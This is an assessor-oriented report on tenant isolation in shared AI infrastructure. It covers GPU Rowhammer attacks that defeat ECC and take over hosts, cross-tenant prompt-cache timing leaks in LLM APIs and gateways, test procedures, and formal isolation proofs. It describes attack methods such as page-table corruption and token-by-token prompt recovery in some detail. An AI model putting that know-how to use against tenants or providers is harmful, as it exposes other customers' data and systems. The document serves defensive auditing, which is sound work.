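After one flip, the pattern identifies the flipped bit and the hardware repairs it. After two, a well-designed code produces a pattern that matches no single position, so the hardware detects an error but can't repair it. Three flips can cause what engineers call silent data corruption, because they can produce the same pattern as a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then flips a correct bit, which adds a fourth error, and records a successful repair.

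NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code (ECC). From the behaviour of one A6000, Lin and colleagues infer that each 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits, enough to correct any single bit flip and detect any two. That can't be quite right, because a code with *r* check bits can give this guarantee for at most 2^(*r*−1) bits in total. With eight check bits the limit is 128 bits, but 16 bytes plus the check byte come to 136. Either the real code is different or it misses some double flips, though the experiments didn't find any that it missed. An assessor who relies on ECC should ask NVIDIA which is true.

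### From damaged models to control of the host

The attack developed over three papers from the University of Toronto. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an A6000 with ECC off. They assumed that the attacker and victim shared a time-sliced GPU, and that the attacker could get the victim's data placed in a memory row it knew was prone to flips. One flip was enough to ruin a model, because changing the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can multiply the weight by 65,536. Accuracy fell sharply in all five image-recognition models they tried, in the worst case from 80% to less than 1%, according to The Hacker News (2025).

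The second attack became public in April 2026. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, again used an A6000 with ECC off, but targeted its page tables, which record the physical memory each process may use. The GPU stores these tables in its own memory, so their bits can flip too. Time-slicing relies on the same tables to keep address spaces separate. The attacking program corrupted its own page table and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It stole secret keys from a victim that was taking turns with it on the GPU, and it cut a model's accuracy to zero by altering one branch in a mathematics library.

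The program also took over the host server, even though the IOMMU limited which host memory the GPU could reach. The GPU driver keeps some of its own data in the permitted regions and uses it without checking. The program corrupted that data to make the driver write where the attacker wanted.

Both attacks needed ECC to be off, as it sometimes is in practice. ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers left it off by default, and GPUHammer notes that AWS and Google let customers turn it off inside their own VMs.

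GPUThor activated the target rows up to 6.6 times as often as before while still evading the tracker. With ECC off, it produced about 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four cards. Some flips were now close enough together to defeat the error-correcting code. In the 16 banks tested, 387 of the 16-byte blocks had two flips, and two blocks had three.

The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the provider of the other three cards, which were rented, didn't offer the option. Across four banks, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The silent corruption let them take over the host with the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also take over the host using uncorrectable errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Preparation took four days and the attack less than two minutes.

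| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC | Use of the GPU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | Off | Attacker and victim take turns | Ruined model accuracy |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | Taking turns for the thefts; attacker alone for the host | Stolen keys, control of the host |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | Attacker alone | Control of page tables in about a minute |
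| GPUThor | A6000 | On | Attacker alone | Hourly crashes, control of the host |

The Next Web reports in *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the attack gives an attacker control of the host on all four cards with ECC on. The paper supports this only for the A6000. Even on that card, the researchers tested only four of 384 banks and found one silent corruption, which is too few to estimate how often others would occur.

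Two other teams published related attacks in 2026. GDDRHammer, from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, hammered rows from both sides on the A6000 and the RTX 3060 and gained access to all the host's memory. GeForge corrupted page tables on an A6000 and also took over the host. Both needed the IOMMU to be off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Sources disagree on whether ECC would have stopped them. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that ECC only slows such attacks, while the GPUThor paper says it stopped every earlier attack.

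### Which accelerators the results cover

GPUThor also tested seven other cards or card families, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, and produced no flips. It tested one gigabyte of memory on each, so it could have missed a flaw elsewhere on the card. The paper says that every GDDR6 card it tested from one family of Ampere chips had flips, but its results list none for the A10, which belongs to that family and uses GDDR6. An operator therefore can't tell from the GPU generation or memory type alone whether a card is vulnerable.

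The tests did not include the A100 or H100, which handle much of the computing in AI clusters. Both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. The only HBM card tested was the A30, and it showed no bit flips. That is mildly reassuring, but the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory work that found flips in an older type of HBM starting at around 20,000 activations. The H100's newer memory has additional error correction inside the chip, but researchers have already caused multiple flips in ordinary server memory that has this feature, so it doesn't prove the H100 is safe.

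None of the Toronto experiments used MIG. MIG should help, because the attacker and the victim must have data in the same bank, and separate GPU instances have their own memory controllers. This reasoning doesn't apply to compute instances, which share their parent GPU instance's memory, and it doesn't rule out an attacker corrupting its own page tables to reach the host. An operator who says that MIG stops Rowhammer is inferring this from the design and should say so.

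### NVIDIA's advice before and after GPUThor

In July 2025, NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on system-level ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that an administrator can check the setting from the server's operating system or through its management controller. An assessor should use both methods and repeat the checks after each handover if tenants can change the setting.

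NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among researchers, NVIDIA advises operators to keep ECC on, turn on the IOMMU and confirm that it is working, and use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. It also advises them to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how tenants share GPUs. OSG warns that ECC is not a complete defence by itself and that a driver update won't fully fix the problem.

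According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the host takeover. The experiments partly support this. The IOMMU blocks the route that uses uncorrectable errors, which made up 94 of the 95 recorded events, but it didn't stop the attack that used the silent corruption. It also doesn't protect another tenant's data on the GPU.

This flaw is harder to track than the container flaw described earlier, because it has no CVE number and version checks won't detect it. Monitoring can also miss it, because the GPU counts a silent corruption as a corrected error. GPUThor found that the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

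Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack only partially effective. That is a fair description of the takeover of a host with ECC on, which took four days to prepare and which the researchers have shown on one card. The description fits crashes less well, since they occurred about once an hour on the same card.

### When one tenant's fault stops the others

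An uncorrectable error on the four vulnerable cards ends every program on the GPU, and nobody can use the card again until the operator resets it. If several tenants are time-slicing it, all of them lose their running work. Lin and colleagues caused an average of 23.5 such errors per day of hammering and took 0.3 hours as a typical repair time from another study. The fraction of time the server would be unavailable is then

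$$\frac{0.3}{24/23.5 + 0.3} \approx 22.7\%.$$

This assumes that the attacker can start again immediately after each repair. An operator who noticed the pattern and moved the tenant would face far less disruption. But some of the damage remains after the tenant leaves, because the GPU retires the affected row after each uncorrectable error and has only eight spare rows per bank. A card becomes eligible for replacement at the ninth error in a bank, and the researchers' A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

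The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can contain such an error, which means stopping only the application that triggers it. This protects bystanders, but not necessarily the victim. The application that triggers the error is the one that reads the damaged data, and it may belong to the tenant under attack. A reset of the whole GPU still stops everyone, including tenants in separate MIG partitions, because they share the chip. The expected results are therefore:

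| Fault in tenant A | B time-slices an A4000–A6000 with A | B time-slices an A100 or later with A | B has a separate MIG instance on an A100 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program uses an invalid address | Unclear, as NVIDIA's documents conflict | Unclear, for the same reason | B continues |
| Uncorrectable error in A's data | B stops until a reset | B continues | B continues |
| Reset of the whole GPU | B stops | B stops | B stops |

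An assessor can check these expectations by causing a controlled fault. She sets up tenants A and B on one GPU that the provider has reserved for the test, so that she can't crash another customer's work. In B she runs a calculation that always gives the same answer and records each result with the time. She first runs it without causing a fault, to learn how often it fails or slows down anyway.

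Then she makes A fail in increasingly serious ways. A's program can exit suddenly, use an invalid address, fill the memory available to it, or hang. After each fault she checks whether B is still running, whether its results are correct, and how long it paused. Wrong results matter more than a crash, because a real customer might not notice them. With MIG, she should repeat the test with A and B in separate GPU instances, and again with them in separate compute instances that share a GPU instance.

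Memory errors are harder to produce on demand. Some diagnostic tools only write a false error into the monitoring system, which tests the alarm but not the containment. She needs a method that makes the hardware itself handle an error, which may require the manufacturer's help. Finally, the operator resets the GPU while B is working, and she records how long B takes to recover and whether it loses any saved data.

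### Assumptions that should trigger a retest

Suppose an operator claimed in July 2026 that its time-sliced A6000 cards were safe from Rowhammer because ECC was on. The first two of the three Toronto results would have seemed to support this, and only a small group had seen the third. When the third became public on 25 August, the claim lost most of its support, although nothing on the cluster had changed. Auditors working to a fixed schedule might not have rechecked the claim for a year.

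The operator could have avoided this by stating the assumption behind the claim, that no attack can flip more than one bit in a block protected by ECC. The publication of GPUThor would then have triggered a retest. Other triggers should include a new GPU or memory model, a new way of sharing, a change in the ECC or IOMMU settings, and a jump in memory errors or retired rows.

A retest has to examine the assumption that failed, so confirming again that ECC is on would be useless. The assessor could run the new attack on a reserved card. With ECC off, GPUThor found a usable flip on each of the four vulnerable cards in less than a minute, so a short test can show that a card is vulnerable. Showing that ECC protects a card takes much longer. The researchers needed about a day per bank for each data pattern, so testing all 384 banks of an A6000 would take more than a year. It would be more practical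 to stop sharing these cards between customers who distrust each other.

A well-chosen trigger for retesting can still come late. The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August. For those 118 days, a customer reading a claim based on ECC could not have known it was out of date. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November. The release should trigger a retest for any operator still sharing these cards, because attackers will no longer have to develop the method themselves.

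## Testing isolation inside a shared model server

When tenants buy access to the same model by the token, often only the model server's bookkeeping separates them. An assessor can test much of that bookkeeping with two ordinary accounts.

### What tenants of one server share

Suppose tenants A and B each have an account with its own secret key. The server uses the key to identify who sent a request and which account to bill. After that, both tenants' requests can share a queue, a batch and the KV cache.

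Many services share more than this. A tenant may have an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on its own examples that the server applies to the common model. The service logs prompts, answers and errors. If the model answers from customers' documents, it finds them through a retrieval index, a database that looks up passages similar to a question. The blog post *Per-Tenant Inference Isolation* (tianpan.co, 2026) claims that services put huge numbers of tenants into a single index to keep search quality steady as they grow. It offers no measurements, so a tester should ask each provider how it builds its index.

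### How a cached prompt speeds up a later one

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word. For each token, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore have the same keys and values until they diverge. With prefix caching, a server computes these shared keys and values once and reuses them.

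vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for that model server, explains the procedure. The server divides a prompt into blocks and gives each block a cache key, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the block's tokens and the previous block's key. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks up its blocks in order, reuses stored results until it reaches a block it doesn't have, and computes the rest. In one of vLLM's examples, with blocks of four tokens, two prompts share their first ten tokens. The second prompt reuses only eight, because its third block matches only in part.

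The server returns the first token sooner when it can reuse stored blocks for a prompt. If A has sent a long confidential document and B then sends the same document, B can infer from the quick reply that somebody else has been using it. B doesn't learn who, and must already have the text or guess it. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers keep cached text for about five minutes to 24 hours.

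B may not need to time the replies, because many providers charge less for cached tokens and state in each reply how many tokens were cached. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's discount on its GPT-5 models was 90%.

### Recovering unknown prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Know What You Asked*, an NDSS security conference paper, that an attacker who can check guesses can sometimes recover another user's prompt one token at a time. They ran a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 under SGLang, another open-source model server, and used a second model to suggest likely next tokens. SGLang's scheduler favoured waiting requests that had more text in the cache, so a correct guess changed the order of the replies and the attacker didn't need precise timings.

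The attack's headline success rates were 99% when the attacker knew the prompt template and wanted the user's details, 98% when it knew the details and wanted the template, and 95% when it knew neither. These rates include partial recoveries. When the attacker knew neither, the attack fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or about 81%. Knowing the template greatly reduced the number of requests needed. With one health template, Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 requests. Recovering the token "Frank" in a history question took 4,093 requests without background knowledge and 24 with it.

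These success rates come from a server with a single victim and no other traffic, which suited the attacker. In a separate test, the recovered text became shorter with more than 200 simulated users, although 200 users together sent less than one request per second. The researchers didn't attack a public service, where a guess may reach a different machine from the one that holds the victim's text. Sun and Xiao read the code of ten serving engines in 2026 and found that all of them, including SGLang, now take requests in order of arrival by default. This removes the signal that Wu and colleagues used, but cached prompts still get faster replies.

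### The audit of 17 providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested real services in September and October 2024. The null hypothesis was that nothing the victim's account had sent affected how quickly the attacker's account got a reply. The victim sent 5,000 random letters. The attacker then sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters and asked for one token of output, so that the response time was the time to the first token. For comparison, the study also timed prompts that nobody had sent before.

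They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported caching only if a gap that large had less than a one in 100 million chance of occurring without caching. Testing a chat model cost at most about $8.50.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for a model that converts text into vectors for search, but shared the audited chat model's cache only within an organisation. Anthropic also shared only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and to their knowledge at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations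 or correcting documentation.

The researchers couldn't recover unknown prompts in practice. One wrong token ends the search, and an attacker can't simply repeat a measurement, because sending a guess puts that guess in the cache.

The results for the nine providers with no detected caching are harder to interpret. DeepSeek was one of them, but its replies included the number of tokens read from the cache, so Gu and colleagues knew that their prompts were hitting it. (These counts also indicated that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.) Some of the other eight may also have been caching prompts without a timing difference that this test could detect.

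### A worked timing test

An assessor can run a small version of this audit. She writes ten marker prompts, each a long random text, and sends each one once from tenant A. From tenant B she then sends the ten markers and ten fresh texts of the same length, in random order. She sends each text from B only once, because a second attempt could find B's own copy. Suppose she gets these invented times, sorted here for convenience:

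| Prompt sent from B | Time to first token (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Markers that A had already sent | 212, 218, 221, 225, 229, 233, 238, 241, 247, 396 |
| Fresh controls | 371, 379, 384, 388, 392, 397, 401, 408, 415, 428 |

Nine markers were faster than every control. The tenth may have gone to a machine that didn't hold A's text. By 300 milliseconds, 90% of the marker replies had arrived and none of the controls, so the largest gap between the distributions is 0.9. If A's prompts had no effect on B, every ordering of the 20 times would be equally likely. With *n* timings of each kind, the chance of a gap of at least *k*/*n* in this direction would then be

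$$P = \binom{2n}{n-k}\Big/\binom{2n}{n} = \binom{20}{1}\Big/\binom{20}{10} = \frac{20}{184{,}756} \approx 0.0001 .$$

This is strong evidence that B can detect A's prompts, but it does not meet Gu and colleagues' threshold. Ten timings of each kind can never meet it, because even perfect separation would occur by chance once in 184,756 times. Fifteen of each can be enough to meet it. With 250 of each, a gap of about 0.27 is enough, so the audit can succeed even when most of the markers miss the cache.

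If the two sets of times look alike, the tester needs to know whether the test could have detected a shared cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks this with four requests. Tenant A sends a long random text, tenant B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends a new one. On a service that separates the tenants, the cached-token counts are zero, zero, positive and zero. A positive second count means that B read A's cache. If the third count is zero, either the cache never stored the text or the requests went to different machines, so Sun and colleagues call the result inconclusive instead of clean.

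A tester should run timing tests with long prompts at a quiet hour, because an attacker can also wait for one. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the timing difference between cached and uncached prompts grows with longer texts and larger models and shrinks as the server gets busier. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the effect of load on a vLLM server running on a small NVIDIA machine. When two extra clients began sending requests, the average difference, relative to the spread of the timings, fell from 0.78 to 0.21.

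### Accounts that a reseller merges

In November and December 2025, Fahey used Gu and colleagues' method to test OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. He found no cache sharing between two accounts that contacted each provider directly. He then sent the same kinds of requests through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes its customers' prompts to many providers, and found sharing at all three. OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated OpenRouter's customers as a single customer and let them share a cache. Sharing stopped when OpenRouter's customers supplied their own provider keys.

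His figures also show that a strict threshold can miss real cache sharing. Through OpenRouter, Groq's cached-token counts showed that one account's prompts were consistently hitting the other's cache. The timings for the same requests gave a probability of 0.0017, so the one-in-100-million rule would have missed the sharing. Such a rule protects a provider from false accusations, but the provider shouldn't treat passing it as proof of isolation.

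Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in August 2026 by running five open-source gateway programs. They found that none of the five, by default, gives each customer a separate credential with the model provider. When two customers shared a credential, one could detect the other's cached text through all five programs, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also tested the commercial models that OpenRouter's customers used most. Of 28 model names, 12 showed sharing between accounts, one showed none on the route they tested, and 11 gave inconclusive results. The researchers did not test the other four.

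The researchers also recovered unknown text through one live service. Their second account had sent eight secret words, each from a known list of four, and they identified the correct sequence out of 65,536 possibilities in 258 requests. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, so this is still a long way from reading arbitrary prompts.

A gateway can't always buy a separate cache for each of its customers. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers simply buy extra ones. Anthropic's direct service separates them by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway's customer should therefore test the whole path its prompts take, including the gateway's backup provider.

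### Separate caches, salts and selective sharing

The simplest defence is to give each tenant its own cache. In vLLM, a request can include a cache salt, a value that the server mixes into the first block's key. Each later key depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every key for the same text, and B's requests can't match A's blocks. The salt is optional, and by default requests without one can reuse each other's cached blocks. W&B, which hosts models for customers, applies prefix caching automatically on supported models and offers the same salt for isolation. W&B tenants should find out what happens to requests sent without a salt.

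Who chooses the salt matters. When Sun and colleagues let customers choose, two who picked the same value shared a cache again, and one component of the gateway LiteLLM dropped the field altogether. The server can avoid this by calculating the salt from the identity it has already checked, as both *KeyPooling* and *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) propose:

$$\text{salt}_A = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{identity of A}).$$

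HMAC is a hash that requires a secret *K*. Only the server knows *K*, so B can't calculate A's salt.

An assessor should also check which hash the server uses. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, which makes it practically impossible for two different blocks to get the same key. Operators can choose a faster hash without that protection, but according to vLLM, a collision could then leak private information between tenants.

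vLLM describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". That is roughly right if tenants' prompts have little in common, and Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit for that reason. But AI agents often start every prompt with the same public instructions and tool descriptions. In 17 such openings from three coding agents, Sun and colleagues counted at least 1,559 shared tokens each.

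They estimated the cost by placing real chat messages after such openings. Complete separation raised the modelled cost to between 2.3 and 3.1 times that of a shared cache. Sharing only the public opening, and applying the salt to everything after it, raised the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%. These are modelled prices for a workload that benefits unusually from sharing, so complete separation would raise costs less for many services. The cheaper design is safe only if the part the operator marks as public never contains private text.

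Other systems try to decide automatically what tenants may share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) introduced SafeKV, which isolates text that it classifies as sensitive. Abu Bakar cites throughput of up to 2.66 times that of separate caches and an average defence success rate above 94%, so some attacks still succeed. CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, lets users share text until it detects suspicious reuse, then restricts that text. Compared with separate caches, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency.

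Sun and Xiao tested several of these defences in November 2026. They measured an attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. An advantage of zero is no better than guessing, and an advantage of one means the attacker is always right. CacheSolidarity's records of who first sent each block became a new leak, which gave the attacker an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

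They also tested keeping one shared cache and delaying fast replies until they look like slow ones. This failed because the server uses the time saved by a cache hit to start other work, so when B's prompt hits the cache, every request queued behind it runs earlier. On an idle vLLM server, one hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner, so an attacker can detect the hit by timing its own requests in the queue. With the server at up to half its capacity, one attempt gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. A busy server therefore weakens the timing signal that Abu Bakar measured but doesn't close the leak.

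Random delays helped only when they were about 9 to 16 times as long as the time saved. The attack was harder on services with several servers, but texts of 4,096 tokens or more were still readable behind a router with two or four servers.

Sun and Xiao prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If tenants can't tell whether another tenant has sent a text, they can't get faster service when one has, and only the provider can keep the savings. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users that needs isolation. If a provider uses delays instead, the assessor has to time both the marker and the requests queued behind it.

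### When other requests change the numbers

Sharing a batch can affect a tenant's answers as well as their timing. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. A model does many additions for each token. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* explains that GPU programs for large batches mainly split the work between requests, while those for small batches split more of it within each request. The order of additions in B's calculation can therefore depend on how many other requests are running.

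The differences are tiny at first, but one can make the model choose a different word, and the rest of the answer may then change. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) notes that this happens even with random word choice turned off. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte describe an experiment in which a large Qwen model, also with random word choice turned off, answered one prompt 1,000 times. It produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

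Strictly, these rounding differences violate noninterference, because A's activity changes what B sees. They reveal little about A's text, but they make a serious fault harder to find. If B's answer already changes from run to run, an assessor can't easily tell whether the server has mixed some of A's data into it.

Batch-invariant computation solves this by performing B's additions in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers in the Qwen experiment were identical. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the feature was still in beta in November 2026, and operators have to turn it on. It works on NVIDIA's A100 and later data-centre GPUs and on some AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM has confirmed it for only certain models, and it may slow the server down.

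With the feature on, the assessor can run an equality test. She sends a fixed set of prompts from B on an otherwise idle server and saves the answers, along with the scores the model gave to each candidate token. She then repeats the prompts while A sends short prompts, very long ones, requests that it cancels halfway, and enough traffic to fill the memory. B's answers and scores should exactly match the saved ones. Comparing the scores can reveal small differences that don't change the answers.

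Without batch invariance, this test would be almost useless for long answers. The most common answer in the Qwen experiment appeared in 78 of 1,000 runs, so two ordinary runs would have matched less than 8% of the time.

Prefix caching can confuse the result. According to vLLM, it doesn't change a model's output, but Gu and colleagues saw small differences in OpenAI's search vectors when a fast reply suggested a cache hit. They suspected that OpenAI stored the cached values at lower precision. The assessor should therefore turn prefix caching off for this test. According to a reply in vLLM's forum thread *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, this keeps stored results within a single request. On a live service, a small difference in output could in principle reveal a cache hit even if the provider had disguised its timing.

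Exact equality does not rule out A's traffic slowing B down. It also applies only to the configuration she tested. If the provider turns batch invariance on for the assessment and off for customers, the test can still detect data mixed between requests, but it no longer shows that customers' answers are independent of one another.

### Negative tests for adapters, logs and indexes

A negative test checks that something forbidden doesn't happen. The four-request sequence is a good pattern for testing the other things a model server shares. A plants a marker and confirms that it can retrieve it, then B tries to reach the marker and fails. Without A's successful retrieval, B's failure could mean that the marker was never stored.

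| Shared component | What A plants | What B tries | What A must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | An invented fact, in the training examples for its adapter | Select A's adapter by name; ask B's own adapter and the common model about the fact | Get the fact from its own adapter |
| Logs | A random string, in one request that succeeds and one that fails | Search the logs, usage reports and error messages | Find the string in its own logs |
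| Retrieval index | A document that contains a random string | Search for its exact words; open it by its identifier; ask the model about it | Find the document by searching |

B logs in with its own key throughout, but some requests should name A as the tenant. A server that uses this field instead of the key to identify the tenant keeps customers separate only if they all fill in the field honestly.

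To test adapters, the assessor should give both tenants' adapters the same name and run them at the same time, so that the server has to keep them apart within a batch. She should also send both the same prompts. The same text produces different attention keys and values under different adapters, so vLLM includes the adapter's identifier in its cache keys. If a provider's software gave two tenants' adapters the same identifier, B could receive results computed with A's weights.

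The assessor needs to search the logs again some hours later, because records may take time to appear. She also needs to check for records that the customer dashboard can access but doesn't display. In the monitoring case described earlier, the dashboard displayed only one tenant's machines, but its key could read every tenant's records. With the provider's permission, she can use the dashboard's credentials to search for A's string and nothing else.

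A retrieval index can reveal information about A's documents to B without returning any of their text. Suppose the index finds the ten passages closest to B's question among all tenants' documents, then removes those that B may not see. If seven belong to A, B gets three results and can infer that other tenants have material on the subject. To test for this, the assessor should save B's results and their similarity scores, upload A's document, and repeat B's search. B's list should stay the same. Many indexes use approximate search, however, so adding any document can slightly change their results. She should therefore first add several unrelated documents from A and measure how much B's list normally varies.

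Finally, tenant A deletes its adapter, log entries and document, and both tenants repeat their attempts. If A can still retrieve any of the deleted data, the service has kept a copy, and the tester should ask the provider where that copy is and who can read it.

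## Proofs about isolation software, and attestation of what is running

A formal proof can cover every possible request, while a tester with two accounts can try only the ones she thinks of. The proof addresses whether the software that separates tenants is correct, but it applies to a mathematical model of that software. A tenant who wants to rely on the proof also needs to know whether a given machine is running that software, which is the purpose of attestation, a report signed by the hardware.

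### Proving that one step leaks nothing

The usual way to prove noninterference is to compare two runs that differ only in a secret. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two copies of a machine that has one public and one private register. Both public registers hold 0, but the private register holds 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the copies apart. Both copies then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one holds 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer can infer the secret. The program would be safe if any two states that looked the same to the observer before a step also looked the same after it.

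In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues applied this idea to a working microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that provides only basic services such as memory protection and message passing. The kernel, also called seL4, divides a machine into partitions, each of which can hold a whole copy of Linux. The researchers modelled the kernel as states and the steps between them. Each step covers either everything a partition does between two timer ticks or one action by the scheduler.

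Write *s* ~ₚ *t* if states *s* and *t* agree on everything that partition *p* is allowed to know. Let *r* be the partition running in *s*, and let *r* ⇝ *p* mean that the policy lets *r* send information to *p*. If *s′* and *t′* are the states one step later, the researchers had to prove, for every partition and every pair of reachable states, that

$$s \sim_p t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{sched}} t \;\wedge\; \bigl(r \rightsquigarrow p \Rightarrow s \sim_r t\bigr) \;\Longrightarrow\; s' \sim_p t' .$$

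If *r* may not send anything to *p*, *r*'s private data can differ between *s* and *t*, but what *p* can observe must still be the same after the step. The middle condition requires the scheduler's records to match, so the same partition is running in both states. Since the condition holds for every step from every reachable state, it also holds for any number of steps in a row.

This property is slightly weaker than full noninterference, because a partition may learn how many turns the others have had. In seL4, it can't infer anything about their activity from that number, because each partition gets a fixed time slice whether it uses it or not. In the earlier example of a time-sliced GPU, B's 10-millisecond task took twice as long when A was busy. With two equal fixed slices, it would take about 20 milliseconds whether or not A was busy, so B would run slower when A was idle but couldn't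 infer A's schedule from the delay.

### From the specification to the code

Murray and colleagues proved the property for a simpler specification of what the seL4 kernel should do, rather than directly for its 8,830 lines of C. An earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows, a relationship called refinement. Murray and colleagues estimate that this approach reduced the work about tenfold.

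However, refinement alone doesn't preserve secrecy. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that may return any integer. A version that returns another user's secret would satisfy that specification. The seL4 team therefore had to remove from the specification every choice that a user's program could observe. That took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, on top of the 25 person-years that the earlier proof had needed. The Isabelle/HOL program checked every step of the reasoning, so a reader can concentrate on the theorem's statement and assumptions.

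The attempt to prove the property also uncovered several possible leaks. For example, seL4 deletes an object when no references to it remain. A partition that gave up its reference could see whether the object disappeared, and so learn whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues say that nobody had explicitly considered this before, although some of the team had worked on the kernel for years. They closed the leak by requiring the operator to keep a spare reference that no partition can delete. A penetration tester would probably have missed the leak too, because the kernel was not malfunctioning.

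### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2013 theorem covers a single-processor machine with all interrupts off except the timer's. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other assumptions: about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, the hardware works as the model predicts, and any device that accesses memory directly is absent or well behaved. On some processors, an automatic check of the finished binary removes the need to trust the compiler. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the company Proofcraft has extended the confidentiality proof to 64-bit Arm.

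An assessor can work from such a list, because checking a few assumptions is much easier than checking a whole kernel. But if the model differs from the real machine, a tenant can be exposed even though the proof is valid. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads. If the kernel failed to clear them when switching partitions, one partition could leave data there for the next, and the proof might still hold. LeftoverLocals, the uncleared GPU memory described earlier, was a real flaw of this type. Rowhammer breaks another assumption, that memory keeps what the software writes to it.

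### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) brought this kind of proof into a commercial cloud in 2026. Its Nitro Hypervisor had grown to include device drivers and business logic, which made it too complicated to verify, so AWS moved the isolation code into a small program called the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still controls which VMs start and where, but it can no longer access a customer's memory directly, and the engine checks every request before acting on it.

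AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the Rust programming language that Isabelle/HOL can reason about. The models and proofs come to about 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 that Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced in December. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, AWS has proved that:

- no unauthorised party can read or change a VM's private data
- verified requests do what the specification requires
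- the code has no runtime errors
- the code has no memory errors, such as buffer overflows

The proof covers less than some of AWS's descriptions suggest. Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". According to the 2026 conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the proof covers the core requests for managing VMs, power management, various utility requests, and part of the handling of memory faults and similar exceptions. Verification of PCI device management and virtual interrupt handling was still to come. An operator normally attaches a GPU to a VM as a PCI device, so the code that controls which VM may use which GPU has probably not been verified yet.

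The engine also doesn't yet run on GPU servers, where most AI tenants would need it. Amazon Science names the M9g and M9gd instances, general-purpose machines built around AWS's Graviton5 processor, as the first to use it. A tenant who rents GPUs from AWS on other hardware can't cite this proof.

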